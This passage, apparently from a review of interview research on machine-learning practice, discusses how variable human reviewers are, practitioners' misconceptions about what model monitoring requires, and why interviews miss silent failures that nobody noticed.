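Practitioners who say that people check their system are describing a procedure, and the experiments on reviewers show how much the results of such checks can vary. A team could truthfully answer that it relies on human evaluation even if its reviewers were misled as often as the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. These findings are less relevant to the interviewees' wish to make retraining decisions themselves, because the experiments tested judgements of single cases.

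Practitioners can also be wrong about their own tools. Some of Shergadwala and colleagues' interviewees thought that a monitor needs all the software required to run the model, but the researchers point out that it can usually work from logs of the inputs and outputs. In a survey limited to what stops companies from monitoring, this misunderstanding would have appeared as a technical barrier.

Interviews are least informative about failures that nobody noticed. Weichbrodt's examples of silent failures include only those that somebody eventually found. A team that found all three of its faults and a team that found three of its thirty will both describe three faults in an interview. The second team may even sound more confident, since it has fewer alarms to report.
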